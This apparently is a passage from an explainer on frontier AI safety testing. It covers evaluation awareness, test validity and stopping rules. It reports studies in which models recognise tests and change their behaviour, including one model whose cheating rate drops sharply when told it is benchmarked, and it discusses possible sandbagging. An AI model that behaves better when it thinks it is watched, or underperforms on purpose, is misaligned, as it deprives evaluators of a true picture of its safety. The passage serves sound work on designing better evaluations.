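Each step leaves some doubt, which matters little when the score is very low. Suppose the danger threshold is solving half the exercises, and better elicitation might add 12 percentage points, about as much as larger budgets added on FrontierMath. A model that scores 10% is still far below the threshold, but one that scores 42% may be above it. Repeating the exercises until the score is accurate to within a point wouldn't show whether it is.

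The institute adds that the exercises may not represent real attacks and that the threshold may be set at the wrong level. For more capable models, it expects developers will also need other arguments, such as evidence about safeguards.

Anthropic ran into this problem with Opus 4.6. On AI research tasks, the model scored roughly at the limit Anthropic had set for easily ruling out a dangerous level of ability. Anthropic then relied mainly on impressions of how the model handled long, complex tasks and on a survey of 16 employees, none of whom thought it could fully automate an entry-level researcher's job. They may well have been right, but nobody knows the error rate of such a survey.

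### When the model recognises the test

Current models are good at telling tests from real use. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, gave 12 models a set of 413 records of evaluations and 333 of real use, and asked whether each was a test. Given one record of each kind, the models would rate the evaluation as more likely to be a test 76% to 89% of the time, depending on the model. The newest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better than their predecessors. Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*, reported that Chinese models had gone from almost no evaluation awareness to near American levels within a few months.

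Li and colleagues measured how well models can recognise a test when asked. In an ordinary test, a model may not consider whether it is being tested, or it may notice and behave no differently. Anthropic examines a model's internal states for awareness that affects behaviour. In 43% of audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, one of its newest models, it found signs that the model had treated the situation as a test and let that influence a substantive choice, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the company gave little or no indication of which way those choices shifted, or by how much.

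Experiments on the size of the effect have given mixed results. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave two Anthropic models a task that tempted them to cheat. Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when an added line stated that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. Fable 5.1's rate only fell from 57% to 53%. These are tentative results from one task. If they held more widely, an evaluation that Fable 5.2 recognised as a test would reveal only about a fifth of its cheating.

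Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, found a bias in the opposite direction. They studied how agents respond to warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks. All six of their models did worse in safety tests than in comparable situations in real use, which would cause false holds. Telling an agent that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference, but telling it what the evaluation measured made a large one. Correct and incorrect descriptions shifted performance in opposite directions. The line that peralice added also described what the benchmark measured, so the two findings may be compatible.

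Other studies found smaller effects. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Sheshadri and colleagues in which only five of 25 models showed a compliance gap of more than 1%. Anthropic tried suppressing the internal activity that Opus 4.6 uses to tell a test from a conversation. In audits, the model then cooperated somewhat more with misuse and with harmful system instructions, but misbehaviour stayed near zero in tests of blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime. The suppression only reduced the model's awareness of being tested, so these results don't show how it would behave without that awareness.

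Anthropic also looked for sandbagging in Opus 4.6. Another model graded 1,000 transcripts from dangerous-capability tests, and a researcher reviewed the suspicious ones. The review found no explicit sandbagging. If the grader missed nothing, the rule of three puts the rate of explicit sandbagging below about 0.3%. Anthropic then checked about 200 tasks for scores that had fallen during training. It found eight. Most of the drops had ordinary causes such as refusals, but it couldn't fully explain two. Anthropic acknowledged that subtle sandbagging could easily escape such checks if the model never put its intentions into words.

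### When testers can't interpret the results

Apollo Research received early versions of Opus 4.6 on January 24 and 26, 2026. Apollo found no egregious misalignment in preliminary tests, but the model often wrote that it might be in a test. In a statement for Anthropic's system card, Apollo said it therefore didn't expect to learn much about the model's alignment without substantial, time-consuming further experiments, so it gave no formal assessment. It asked readers not to treat its testing as evidence for or against the model.

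In the British institute's own tests, by contrast, Opus 4.6 mentioned being evaluated in only 2.3% of interactions, compared with 11.0% for Opus 4.5. But when the institute asked the models which of two conversations was an evaluation, Opus 4.6 was right 80% of the time, compared with 72% for Opus 4.5. Testers who only count how often a model mentions being evaluated can therefore miss a growing ability to recognise tests. The institute found no sabotage of safety research, but warned that evaluation awareness made this result harder to interpret.

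Anthropic released the model based on other evidence. *When the evaluator becomes the evaluated* criticises Anthropic for treating Apollo's inconclusive result as a minor procedural detail. Apollo seems to have acted correctly, since it could easily have reported that it found nothing serious and let readers take that as a pass.

Besides pass and fail, a stopping rule should let testers declare a test invalid when the model behaves differently in it than in use. An invalid test doesn't count towards clearance, however many clean trials it contains. If passing that test is a condition of release, the developer has to hold the model until it passes a valid one. An invalid verdict doesn't mean that the model is unsafe.

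Testers need to decide in advance what makes a test valid and apply that standard regardless of how much harm they find. Otherwise, a developer could declare a test invalid because it went badly, which would give an unsafe model another chance to pass.

### Checking the test before counting trials

Testers should check the test before they run the planned number of trials. For the poison test, the developer could first test its current public model, whose harm rate in use it can estimate from monitoring. If the test gives a very different rate, the developer should draw new requests from real conversations.

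In a test of ability, testers can raise the token budget and see whether scores improve. McFadyen and colleagues treat a gain of less than one percentage point per tenfold increase in tokens as a sign that scores are levelling off. If scores are still climbing, testers need larger budgets or better tools before they can conclude much from a count of failures.

Testers can check whether a model recognizes tests by asking it to tell test requests from real ones. GPT-5.2 labelled 5.1% of OpenAI's simulated conversations as tests, about the same as the 5.4% for real conversations. It labelled nearly everything from traditional evaluations as tests. Li and colleagues recommend reporting such figures alongside safety results, but they warn that a model might not answer honestly.

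Testers can also compare the model's behaviour with and without a line that explains the purpose of the test. When harm rates are low, this comparison takes more trials than the test itself. Detecting a drop in the harm rate from 1% to 0.1% takes about 830 trials with the line and 830 without, by the method behind Kaur's figure of 3,700 prompts for comparing two models. The line might change nothing if the model had already recognised the requests as tests, so finding no difference is reassuring only if the model takes the requests without the line for real ones.

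When a test fails one of these checks, repeating it won't help. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) proposes an audit that narrows the claim to what the results can support. In the poison test, the narrower claim might be "the model refuses these requests when it recognises a test", which isn't enough to clear the model.

Testers may also need evidence from outside the test. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, from the AI governance research group GovAI, recommends giving independent evaluators employee-like access to a developer's systems, staff and documents. The evaluators could then examine the alignment of the models the developer uses internally, and how the developer monitors and restricts them.

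Apollo's experience shows that designing a different test can take longer than the launch schedule allows, while rerunning the old one is quick and adds to the number of clean trials. A developer should therefore choose a fallback test before the evaluation begins and leave time for it before launch.
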